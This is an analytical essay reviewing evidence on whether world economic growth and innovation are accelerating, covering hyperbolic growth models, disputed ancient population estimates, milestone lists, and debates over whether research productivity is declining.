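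| Growth mode | Doubling time, modes added | Doubling time, flexible transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Intermediate | 58 years | none needed |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The 6.3-year doubling time in the last row is much shorter than the 15 years the world economy actually took to double. In the flexible version, the change from farming to industry is so slow that the industrial mode does not become the larger part of the economy until 2020.

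Both versions fit the estimates with an average error below 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison overstates the advantage of the growth modes, because each version has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has at most three. A curve with more adjustable numbers can nearly always get closer to the data.

Hanson also used past jumps to predict the next one. In the flexible version, if the coming jump multiplies the growth rate by about as much as earlier ones did, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He called this estimate remarkably precise, but the same reasoning with added modes gives doubling times from about 18 days to four years. The timing is also uncertain. The flexible version put the next jump in 1976 or 1996, and both dates had passed when Hanson revised the paper in 2000. In a later post, *Testing My Growth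 Model*, he concedes that the data for the earliest eras are poor and moves the jump to some time within the next century or so. Three modes provide only two jumps, which is a very small sample for a forecast.

Roodman preferred a single curve but allowed for chance. His data begin in 10,000 BC with an output of $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) and end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B, and random shocks such as plagues and wars move output away from its expected path. These shocks have lasting effects because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Growth is exponential if B is 0, but output reaches infinity at a finite date if B is above 0.

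The best fit puts B at about 0.55, so an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. Roodman then ran the model forward from 2019 thousands of times. The median run reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. When he started the runs in 10,000 BC instead, the median date was 1527, and some runs took off before 3000 BC. Real history was slower than the median run, but well within the normal range.

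Roodman also tested how well the model would have predicted output at each date from earlier data. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the paths simulated from data up to 1700, and the model also underestimated output in 1870 and 1913. Since 1990, it has overestimated output four times in a row. His fitted curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would take growth of about 11% a year from the 2019 level. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend.

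An infinite economy is impossible, but Roodman doesn't think this is a reason to discard the curve, because the same behaviour appears in standard growth models once technology depends on investment. Suppose an economy starts with one unit of technology and one unit of everything else, and output is the product of the two. In the first generation, investment adds one unit to each, so output grows fourfold, from 1 to 2 × 2 = 4. With four times the output, the next generation adds four units to each, and output grows ninefold, to 6 × 6 = 36. If technology instead improves at a fixed rate regardless of investment, the runaway growth disappears.

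Real economies take time to adopt inventions, so output can't become infinite, but it could still grow very fast. Economies can also run down their natural resources. When Roodman (2020) added resources that production uses up to his model, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* concludes that over the long term the world economy tends towards instability rather than the steady growth that industrial countries have had for a century. Roodman treats the date 2047 as a symptom of this instability, and reading it as a forecast would be a mistake.

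### How much of the early record is guesswork

All these curves rely on population estimates for periods before censuses. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, tried to trace these estimates to their sources. As far as he can tell, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Estimates of ancient populations differ enormously. For 4000 BC, the historical atlas that Kremer mainly uses gives 7 million people, while another series in his appendix gives 86.5 million. For the year 1, his sources range from 133 million to 300 million, and von Foerster's equation gives 95 million, which is below all of them. The choice of estimates can determine whether growth appears to accelerate. In the atlas, population rose from 170 million in the year 1 to 265 million in 1000, or 0.044% a year. In the demographer John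 Durand's estimates, it rose only from 300 million to 310 million, or about 0.003% a year.

Kremer repeated his test with three other sets of estimates, including Durand's, and the relationship held each time. These results are weaker evidence than they would be if the sets were independent. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) finds that many long series merely join pieces of the same six datasets, and that Durand's table summarises earlier work without adding new estimates.

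The output figures for early times add little information beyond the population estimates. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, combined population estimates with guesses at income per person. Hanson explains that those guesses came from a formula linking income to population growth. Estimated income therefore rises whenever estimated population growth speeds up.

The same problem affects a popular argument that the trend was regular enough for people to have extrapolated it long ago. No ancient economist had the necessary figures, which modern scholars reconstructed already knowing what happened later. Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict the date of infinity to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. *1960*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, similarly claims that economists in ancient Egypt and Rome would have arrived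 at the early twenty-first century.

Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but argues that no evidence shows this continued an older trend. He thinks a single transition from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well. The better-grounded datasets he examined, some of them archaeological, are weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. He also found that, with more recent data for one of its parameters, Kremer's model might not produce hyperbolic growth at all.

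In a reply below the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but thought that dropping them mostly returns the question to where it was before anyone looked at the data. A model with several separate jumps also has many more adjustable numbers, so it should have to fit much better to be preferred. In his view, it fits badly in the one period with decent records. Kremer's figures support this, with population growth rising from about 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century to 0.33% in the early eighteenth, 0.58% in the early nineteenth, 0.8% around 1900 and 2% in the 1960s. If the economy had switched quickly from one constant growth rate to another, the figures would not show this gradual rise.

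Christiano's last point is persuasive against sudden jumps but less so against Garfinkel, because a single transition spread over four centuries would look much the same. The evidence does establish that growth sped up for at least three hundred years before the 1960s. We don't know whether it was also speeding up between the building of the pyramids and the Black Death.

Roodman also replied, in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*. He objected that Garfinkel mostly tests whether growth rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy (a B of 1), when any B above 0 produces a curve that reaches infinity. He also complained that people on both sides judge fits by eye, without saying how large the errors should be or whether one error should affect the next, which lets almost any curve pass.

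However, his own model couldn't explain nineteenth-century growth as random noise, so he found it plausible that growth accelerates in separate episodes and that the last one is already over. He added that episodic growth does not rule out another explosion, since Hanson's version also leads to one. *A note on historical economic growth* similarly argues that if history consists of growth modes, a faster one may follow. We can't tell from the old data how likely that is.

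### Lists of great events

Other authors list important events instead of using population or output, and infer that progress is speeding up if the gaps between events keep shrinking. The historian Henry Adams was an early believer in acceleration. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how in 1904 he derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal output, and later predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

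Fisher and Severini summarise Kurzweil's more elaborate law of accelerating returns as a cascade of S-curves. Each technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, as vacuum tubes did. A new technology then takes over, and each new curve is steeper than the last. Kurzweil starts the pattern at the Big Bang, continues it through the first living things and the first brains capable of abstract thought, and projects it forward to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

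Kurzweil usually calls progress exponential, but elsewhere he makes the much stronger claim that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. His argument also assumes that whenever a technology stalls, another will replace it. This has often happened with computing hardware, but his examples can't show that it must.

His best-known plots show the time since each milestone on one axis and the time until the next milestone on the other, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line. Critics answer that people remember recent events better and so include more of them, and that this alone would produce the line. If someone lists one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on down to ten years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before and the plot is perfectly straight. Someone in 1500 who also remembered recent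 events better could have drawn the same line, with the milestones crowded together just before 1500.

Kurzweil tried to answer this objection by plotting 15 lists from different authors and institutions together. This reduces the influence of one person's taste, but it can't remove a bias that all the authors share. There is also no agreed scale on which the first cell and the personal computer count as milestones of equal size.

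The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected many of those lists, drew the opposite conclusion from them. In 2002 he measured change by the spacing between milestones, assuming they were equally important, and fitted both an exponential curve and an S-curve. He preferred the S-curve, which implied that change was fastest around the end of the twentieth century and would slow from then on. Later he argued that the decline had begun by the late 2010s. He and Kurzweil could reach such different forecasts because an exponential and the first half of an S-curve are nearly identical, and the data stop roughly where the two curves begin to diverge. Modis's forecast is at least as plausible as Kurzweil's, but it depends on the same lists and the same assumption of equal importance.

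*A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (Huebner, 2005) put the peak much earlier, in 1873. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, measured innovation per head by taking a published list of events in science and technology and dividing the number of events by the world's population. The list had 7,200 entries since the end of the Dark Ages, according to Reason (2005). Innovation per head fell after 1873. Huebner fitted a curve with a ceiling, which he called the economic limit of technology, and estimated that the world had already reached 85% of it and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038.

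Huebner's second measure was American patents per head. According to Reason, these peaked in 1915, had halved by 1985 and recovered to 75% of the peak by 1999. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* points out that patent law changed greatly over the period, so the patent count is weak support. It also reports that a 2012 study by Michael Woodley compared Huebner's index with others made for different purposes and found close agreement, with a correlation of 0.865 for one based on the book *Human Accomplishment*. This suggests that Huebner's list wasn't unusual, but it doesn't show that the lists are right, since historians writing separate books may still overlook the same things.

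Reason calls Huebner's list subjective, a criticism that applies equally to Kurzweil's. Huebner's list probably has the opposite bias, undercounting recent inventions because historians hesitate to call an invention significant before they have seen its effects. That hesitation lasts only a few decades, however, so it could explain a decline that starts around 1960 but hardly one that starts in 1873. A better explanation may be that modern advances come in many small steps from large teams. A historian can easily list the telephone as one invention but may leave out a thousand improvements to mobile networks.

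The strongest objection to Huebner's argument is that, even if his figures are right, he shouldn't divide by population. World population rose from about 1.3 billion in 1875 to 6.1 billion in 2000, so if innovation per head had halved, total innovation would still have more than doubled. Likewise, the American population nearly tripled between 1915 and 1999, so 75% as many patents per head means about twice as many patents. Since everyone can use the same idea, living standards depend on total innovation. A fall in innovation per head is consistent with ideas getting harder to find, but it doesn't show that technology is nearing a limit. Huebner inferred the limit from the shape of the curve, and the height of an S-curve is very hard to estimate until growth has clearly begun to level off.

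### Why the acceleration stopped

Hyperbolic population growth ended mainly because people had fewer children, and it ended while the world was getting richer. The simplest explanation is instead that the world began to run out of room. *End of the world in 2026?*, a blog post that compares von Foerster's curve with the actual population, attributes the curve's failure to its lack of any limit on resources. But if a shortage of resources had slowed growth, people should have been getting hungrier and poorer.

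Kremer's full model explains the slowdown without a resource limit. Population can't adjust immediately when technology improves, because people take years to have and raise children. In ancient times technology advanced so slowly that population kept pace and income stayed near subsistence. As the population grew, technology advanced faster, until population could no longer grow fast enough to use up the gains and income per person began to rise. According to Kremer, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century.

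When people with low incomes earn more, more of their children survive and they can afford to have more. At higher incomes, further increases lead people to have fewer children. Kremer mentions several explanations that economists have proposed. As wages rise, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising a child, especially women who could take better-paid work. Parents also spend more on educating each child. Demographers call this shift from large families to small ones the demographic transition. It reached different countries at different times, but the world's population growth rate began to fall after 1968.

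This broke the loop between population and output. People kept inventing, and inventions kept raising output, but the extra output now led to higher incomes instead of more people. In the growth models, k had been about 3 in a farming world where land took a third of output. It falls to zero once families stop growing with income, and becomes negative if richer people have so few children that the population shrinks, which could happen to human research in the coming decades.

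Growth per person didn't collapse when this happened, because the number of researchers could keep rising as countries moved a larger share of their people into research and poor countries began to educate theirs. This has supported fairly steady growth, but the share of people in research can't rise forever. The old loop had no such limit as long as better farming kept producing more people.

Growth sped up for centuries without machines that designed their successors, so such machines can't be a requirement for every kind of acceleration. Steam engines drove the lathes that cut parts for better steam engines, but people drew the plans. The acceleration did require something that could improve technology and that better technology could multiply in turn. Roodman considers artificial intelligence the most plausible candidate if growth ever takes off again, because machines that do research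 could multiply with output as people once did.

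## Research effort set against results: the whole economy, chips, crops and medicine

Rich countries have kept growing by moving more people into research, so their prospects depend heavily on how much each researcher achieves. The most thorough attempt to measure this is by Bloom and colleagues, in a 2017 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. They compared research effort with results for the American economy as a whole, computer chips, four crops, several areas of medicine and more than a thousand listed companies. Research productivity fell in almost every case. Few people deny that research effort has risen, but critics dispute how Bloom and colleagues measured the results.

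### From research budgets to effective researchers

Research budgets pay for equipment and materials as well as people, but Bloom and colleagues divide the whole amount by the average earnings of male college graduates. Those earnings were $20,516 in 1976, so a laboratory with a budget of $10 million counted as 487 effective researchers. If graduates' pay later tripled, the laboratory would need $30 million to count as the same number.

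Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by wages instead of prices because the hypothesis of constant research productivity is about numbers of people. Wages rise as technology improves, so the same team costs more each year even after inflation. If they had corrected only for inflation, the team would have seemed to grow and its productivity to fall, even if the hypothesis were true.

Dividing by wages also adjusts roughly for talent, since less able recruits earn less and add less to the total. But more people go to college now than in 1940, so the average graduate may be less talented. Pay for researchers of a given ability would then have risen faster than average graduate pay, and dividing by the average would overstate the growth of research effort.

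In the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019), Bloom and colleagues check their main estimate, that economy-wide research productivity falls by 5.1% a year. When they add a percentage point a year to wage growth, the decline is 4.1% a year. When they divide research spending by GDP per person instead of wages, it is 4.4%. A direct count of full-time American researchers follows almost the same path as the estimate based on spending.

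### The whole economy

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues measure results by TFP growth, averaged by decade. Between the 1930s and the early 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because TFP growth also fell, by a factor of about 1.8 (41 / 23). Most of the fall in research productivity comes from the rise in research effort rather than the slowdown in growth.

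A 41-fold fall is the same as 5.36 halvings, since 2 to the power 5.36 is 41. The period covers about 73 years:

73 years / 5.36 halvings = 13.6 years per halving

Bloom and colleagues round this to 13 years and conclude that the United States must double its research effort that often to keep growth steady. At 4.3% a year, effort has actually doubled about every 16 years, not quite fast enough to do so. Research productivity declined unevenly, and it rose slightly in the 1990s because TFP growth recovered by more than effort rose.

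This doesn't prove that any one product has become harder to improve, because researchers may have spread across more products, as in product-variety models. So Bloom and colleagues also tracked individual products.

Data on single products can't settle the question alone either, because progress in each might slow while people kept inventing new ones, as they did when electric power followed steam. But if all growth came from new products, the economy-wide figures would be the right test of whether inventing them had become harder, and those figures show the 41-fold fall.

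Neither test rules out the possibility that all the extra researchers went into improving existing products, where progress got harder, while a fixed number kept inventing new products as easily as before. Bloom and colleagues admit this, but they know of no growth model that explains why the number inventing new products would stay fixed while the population grew.

### Chips, crops, medicine and companies

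The table gives their main results, with a range where the figures depend on which research they count. The last column is β, the strength of diminishing returns. They don't estimate it for medicine because they don't measure medical progress as a percentage growth rate.

| Case | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy, 1930s–2000s | TFP | 23-fold | −5.1% | 3.1 |
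| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Transistors per chip | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 5.3- to 23-fold | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 7.3- to 23-fold | −4.4% to −7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 1.7- to 11-fold | +1.3% to −3.4% | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | 2.0- to 6.1-fold | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
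| New drugs, 1970–2015 | Drugs approved | 9-fold | −3.5% | – |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 3.5- to 14-fold | −0.6% to −5.1% | – |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 5.9- to 16-fold | −6.8% to −10.1% | – |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 5.1- to 24-fold | −3.7% to −7.2% | – |
| Listed firms, over three decades | Sales | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |

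The chip figures test Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers worldwide. Many of these firms also did other research, so they used patents to estimate the relevant share. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 but 8% in 2010. When they weight every firm's spending this way, research effort rises 8-fold instead of 18-fold, and on a broader count it rises 26-fold.

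Intel's own research effort rose 347-fold, mostly because the company was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research. A study that left out early leaders such as Fairchild would therefore underestimate the original effort and find too steep a fall in research productivity. Discoveries borrowed from other fields would instead make chip researchers look more productive than they were. Such borrowing could explain the fall only if they had more to borrow in the 1970s than later.

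Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year. Bloom and colleagues smoothed out the effects of weather and compared yield growth with public and private research spending on each crop. In the table, the larger increases in effort are for research on better seeds alone, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification. The smaller increases are for a wider measure that also includes research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides. Cotton is an exception on the wider measure, because effort rose only 1.7-fold and research productivity went up.

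Yields also depend on what else farmers put into their fields, so for American farming as a whole the appendix uses TFP, which accounts for those inputs. Research productivity still fell, by 2.4% to 4.7% a year under the alternative wage series. A review published by the OECD also finds that progress in American agriculture has slowed by measures other than yields, and that a changing climate or worse pests can't easily explain the slowdown.

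In medicine, the simplest yardstick is the number of new drugs that the American regulator approves each year. This number has shown little trend, while research effort in the pharmaceutical industry rose ninefold. The number of drugs per unit of effort had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but it then recovered somewhat, leaving a fivefold fall by 2014. Counting drugs gives a minor treatment the same weight as a cure, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated how many years of life progress against particular diseases had saved:

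years saved per person = share of deaths due to the disease × years lost per death × percentage fall in its death rate

Suppose a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, each death costs 20 years of life, and the death rate from it falls by 2%. The gain is then 0.25 × 20 × 0.02, or 0.1 years per person, which is 100 years for every 1,000 people. (These figures are invented, but the actual gain for cancer was slightly above 100 around 1990 and fell to about 60 in the 2000s.)

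Spending figures for single diseases are hard to find, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures effort by the number of scientific papers or clinical trials on each disease. The gain per published cancer trial fell from more than 8 years of life for every 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one year in 2006. But research productivity for cancer had been rising before the mid-1980s, so research in a field may get easier for a while before it gets harder.

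For cancer as a whole, the measured decline in research productivity depends heavily on whether research is counted in clinical trials or papers. Over 31 years, productivity fell 4.8-fold per trial but only 1.2-fold per paper.

A few products and diseases may not represent the whole economy, and some growth models treat each firm as a separate product. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied listed companies that reported research spending after 1980, using sales growth as the main measure of results. Among 469 firms with data for three decades, research productivity fell 9.2-fold on average. It rose in 12% of them and stayed roughly constant in only 4%. Research productivity also fell when results were measured by employment, stock-market value or sales per worker.

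The figures for companies probably exaggerate the problem. Firms often join the stock market while they are growing unusually fast, then slow down as they mature, however good their research is. Bloom and colleagues also leave out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, but when they count those decades as 1% growth instead, the fall only shrinks from 9.2-fold to 7.9-fold.

Two recent studies of American manufacturing disagree about the cause of the productivity slowdown. Lashkari and Pearce (2026) note that research spending has risen across firms and industries, and attribute the slowdown to declining research productivity. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used Census Bureau data for 1976 to 2018 and found that the returns to research had risen sharply. They conclude that competing innovations now make a firm's technology obsolete sooner.

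Suppose a firm's research adds 3% a year to its productivity and obsolescence takes away 1%, so it grows by 2%. If research later adds 5% but obsolescence takes away 4%, the firm grows by only 1%, even though its research achieves more. On this account, ideas aren't getting harder to find, but firms still need more research to grow at the same rate. Bloom and colleagues' measure can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it includes only the growth that remains after obsolescence.

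### Why chips improved so fast

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, yet chips have the smallest β in the table apart from the odd result for cotton. Their β is small because chips also improved much faster. If λ is 1, β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips this is 6.8 / 35, or about 0.2.

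With β at 0.2, each doubling of the transistor count makes the next doubling only 15% harder, since 2 to the power 0.2 is 1.15. Chips went through about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and 1.15 to the power 21 is roughly 19, close to the measured 18. For corn, even with the lower β of 4.5, a doubling of yields makes further growth about 23 times as hard. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept expanding chip research despite its falling productivity because so many industries wanted better chips.

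Differences in β affect whether a feedback loop would accelerate growth. With λ at 1, growth across the whole economy would accelerate only if each doubling of technology raised research effort more than 8.6-fold, but for chips a rise of just over 15% would be enough. A loop through one fast-moving technology might therefore accelerate even if a loop through the whole economy would not. People who expect AI software to improve itself need an estimate of β for software rather than the economy-wide figure.

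If λ is below 1, part of the measured decline comes from researchers duplicating each other's work. With λ at 0.5, the economy-wide figures imply a β of about 1.8 instead of 3.1. Acceleration is no easier, though, because duplication also reduces what extra researchers contribute. A doubling of technology would then have to multiply research effort about 12-fold.

### The unit of an idea

Guzey and colleagues argue that Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea is arbitrary, and their main evidence is the huge rise in research productivity that appears when an idea means a fixed number of transistors. A chip with 2,000 transistors that grows by 35% gains 700 transistors, while a chip with 2.3 billion that grows by 35% gains about 800 million. By their calculation, the number of transistors per chip was growing 1,155,546 times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers:

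| What one idea adds | Change in ideas per year | Change in researchers | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed percentage | None | 18-fold rise | 18-fold fall |
| A fixed number of transistors | 1,155,546-fold rise | 18-fold rise | 64,197-fold rise |

Guzey and colleagues printed a reply from Bloom and colleagues with their essay. In it, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit, and say they chose percentages because exponential growth lies behind the rise in living standards. They claim that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, which is true of chips however anyone defines an idea. The reply is sound, but this claim is narrower than their paper's title suggests, as they had already admitted.

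Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of choosing units inconsistently. Bloom and colleagues measure gains in life expectancy in years, because American life expectancy has risen by a steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950. They measure gains in crop yields in percentages, even though yields have also risen roughly in a straight line. If people always choose the unit that makes progress look steady, measured research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

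In medicine, whether research productivity fell or rose can depend on how ideas are assumed to extend life. Guzey and colleagues calculate that it fell 1.9-fold between 1975 and 2006 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to life expectancy, but rose 1.2-fold if each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last. The second assumption seems plausible because the risk of death climbs steeply with age.

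For crops and the economy, research productivity fell sharply whichever unit we use. The unit matters much less than it does for chips, because it makes a large difference only when the technology itself has changed enormously. Transistors per chip rose more than a millionfold, while corn yields only about doubled, so switching from percentages to bushels reduces the 52-fold fall on the seed-research measure to about 26-fold. Total factor productivity rose roughly 3.3-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, so the 41-fold fall in research productivity for the whole economy becomes about 12-fold.

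Guzey and colleagues then try to remove the chip result even in percentage terms, with four successive assumptions. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the 18-fold rise in effort to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues also found. If half of the remaining research went into other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells, the rise is 4-fold. If the ablest engineers also left for software firms and the average chip researcher became a quarter as productive, effective effort didn't rise. If ageing, bureaucratic firms also made research twice as hard, chip ideas became twice as easy to find.

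They themselves call it extremely unlikely that the number of researchers needed stayed constant, but the exercise shows how uncertain the 18-fold figure is. Their assumption about talent relies on pay varying much less than ability. Steve Wozniak, for example, designed Apple's first computer while an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, where he earned about $25,000 in 1976, only 22% more than the average male graduate. The assumption about bureaucracy is less convincing as an objection, since it would help explain the fall in research productivity rather than show that it didn't happen.

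Both sides agree that progress in one field can slow while new fields open up. In an interview that Guzey and colleagues quote, Bloom says it is "pretty obvious" that individual areas slow down, and that the real question is whether enough new ones appear. The case studies refute the product-variety models, but only evidence from the whole economy can answer Bloom's question, and that evidence depends on TFP.

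### Whether TFP measures innovation

Guzey and colleagues think nobody should use total factor productivity (TFP) to measure innovation. American TFP fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy increased by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its output per person had doubled. If TFP tracked technology closely, Italy's technology would have been worse in 2019 than in 1970.

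Guzey and colleagues also point to free goods such as Wikipedia, which has almost no revenue to count towards GDP, unlike the printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica* it displaced. They add that many talented people now work at companies such as Google, whose main product is free to users.

These examples show that TFP measures innovation poorly over a decade or in a single country. But for research productivity to have stayed constant, the figures would have to be missing an implausible amount of innovation. If the earlier figures were accurate, cancelling a 41-fold fall would require true growth of 41% a year where 1% was measured. Even with true growth of 3%, research productivity would have fallen about 14-fold.

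If growth in recent decades was really three times as fast as the statistics show, however, diminishing returns are considerably weaker than a β of 3.1 implies. Bloom and colleagues don't address the objection to TFP in their reply, so 3.1 is best treated as a rough estimate that may well be too high.

Even Paul Romer, whose model assumed constant research productivity, has given up that assumption. He said in 2018 that his model predicted far too much acceleration as the number of researchers grew, and that Charles Jones was right to want some kind of diminishing returns. Guzey and colleagues doubt that anyone still believes doubling research effort would double economic growth.

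### Growth in equal steps

The slowdown in TFP growth is also consistent with steady progress if, as Philippon argues, TFP rises by a fixed amount each year, because that amount is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. He sets American TFP at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has risen by about 0.0245 a year since. That was growth of 2.45% at first. By 1987 TFP had roughly doubled, so the same increase was growth of only 1.2%, and by 2019 it was about 0.9%.

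To test this, he imagined two forecasters in 1983 who both had the TFP figures since 1947. One fits an exponential curve and the other a straight line, and each predicts TFP up to 2019. The exponential forecast is much too high, while the straight line stays close to what happened. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts have errors 30% to 60% larger than the straight line's.

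Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, repeated the comparison with a method that updates the weight on each model as new data arrive. They began with a weight of 90% on exponential growth. American data up to 1960 didn't show which model fit better, but by 2022 nearly all the weight had moved to growth in equal steps. The result was the same for most of the other countries. Ireland was an exception, probably because its GDP is so distorted, and the evidence for China was ambiguous.

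Professional forecasters have a reason to use whatever model works, and their forecasts since the early 1990s fit straight-line growth much better than exponential growth. The straight-line model also came closer to actual TFP than the forecasters did. Forecasts by the White House's Council of Economic Advisers fit the straight-line model too, apart from some very optimistic ones published between 2017 and 2021.

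Growth in equal steps supports the argument of Guzey and colleagues, who noticed the straight line in American TFP before Philippon did. If exponential growth was never normal for the economy, falling percentage growth needn't mean that researchers are failing. But equal steps don't show that research is as productive as ever. If the number of researchers has multiplied while the steps have stayed the same size, each step now takes more researchers. Bloom and colleagues make this point in their reply, and it holds whatever unit is used to measure ideas.

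Callum Jones and colleagues suggest that their results put β close to 1 for the whole economy. With β at 1, a constant number of researchers would produce equal steps, and a growing number would produce increasingly large ones. The steps haven't grown, so either β is above 1 or effort has risen much less than the spending figures imply. The second explanation is possible, because official figures for research spending leave out much of what firms do to improve their products. But true effort would have grown more slowly than measured spending only if the share left out had shrunk.

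Equal steps count against the claim that innovation is accelerating. By this measure, innovation has neither slowed nor accelerated since the war. The acceleration in the longer record comes from a few breaks when the steps became larger. At the latest break, around 1930, the American step more than tripled, which Philippon connects with the large-scale use of electricity.

*Is growth linear not exponential*, an internet post on Philippon's paper, accepts the evidence for the twentieth century but notes that over longer periods the model becomes a series of straight lines with breaks between them. If each line is steeper than the last, the series can look very like an accelerating curve. The model doesn't predict when a break will come or how large it will be, so we can't use it to predict whether artificial intelligence will cause another.

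### Performance curves

Other researchers track how individual technologies improve, without considering research effort. Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and a colleague collected data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. In 2013 they published a test of several formulas for predicting costs, using only the data available at the time of each prediction.

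Two formulas did especially well. Under the generalised form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Wright's law did slightly better, but the two are hard to separate because production often grows exponentially. If each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20% and total production doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7% a year, so both laws hold.

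Most of the technologies followed an exponential curve reasonably well, but at very different rates. The cost of a transistor fell by roughly 40% a year and the cost of solar panels by about 10%, while the costs of many chemicals fell by only a few per cent. Some technologies outside the group hardly improve at all. The inflation-adjusted price of coal, for example, has shown no lasting fall for more than a century.

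Most of these technologies therefore didn't accelerate in the stricter sense. Information technology may be an exception. In 2011 Nagy and three colleagues examined six long data series on storing, transmitting and processing information, five of which begin in the nineteenth century. None of them fit steady exponential growth, because the doubling times had shrunk.

This is some of the best evidence for Kurzweil's view. Each series joins several technologies that did the same job, as when optical fibre replaced copper cable, and the later ones improved faster. But the researchers chose these series because information technology had done so well, and nobody has shown the same pattern for houses or surgery. The number of people working on computing and communications also grew enormously after the nineteenth century, so doubling times could have shrunk even if every advance made the next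 one harder.

Performance curves can't show what causes improvement. Total production rises along with research spending, experience and advances in other fields, so a good fit to Wright's law doesn't prove that making more of something causes its cost to fall. A forecaster who extends the curve also assumes that all these things will keep growing as before.

Moore's law shows how much this assumption can matter. Transistor counts followed an almost straight line on a logarithmic scale from 1971 to 2014, and the rise in research effort, which was 18-fold, can't be seen in that line. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, with β at 0.2, growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014. The number of transistors on a chip would have risen about a thousandfold instead of more than a millionfold.

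## Patents and scientific papers

Output data can make inventors look unproductive even when they aren't. If plant breeders developed better corn every year but farmers didn't buy the new seed, because they hadn't heard of it or thought it too risky, yields would stop rising, and a study like that of Bloom and colleagues would conclude that breeding had become harder. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* uses this example to argue for measuring ideas before they reach the market. Patents and scientific papers make this possible, since each one records something that its authors thought worth protecting or publishing.

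### Patents per research dollar

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) links Census Bureau records on private nonfarm US firms from 1977 to 2021 with the firms' patents. Research spending almost tripled after inflation, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. Bloom and colleagues found much the same gap. The paper then tests separately whether research still leads to as many patents and whether patents still lead to growth.

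Fort and colleagues found that by the 2010s, firms were getting about 1.5 times as many patents per research dollar as in the late 1970s. The rise in patents per researcher was probably larger, because they adjusted spending for inflation rather than for changes in researchers' pay. Companies listed on the stock market got fewer patents per research dollar at the end of the period than at the start. But listed companies hold a shrinking share of American patents, as do manufacturers, whose share fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s. A study limited to either group therefore misses much of the newer invention.

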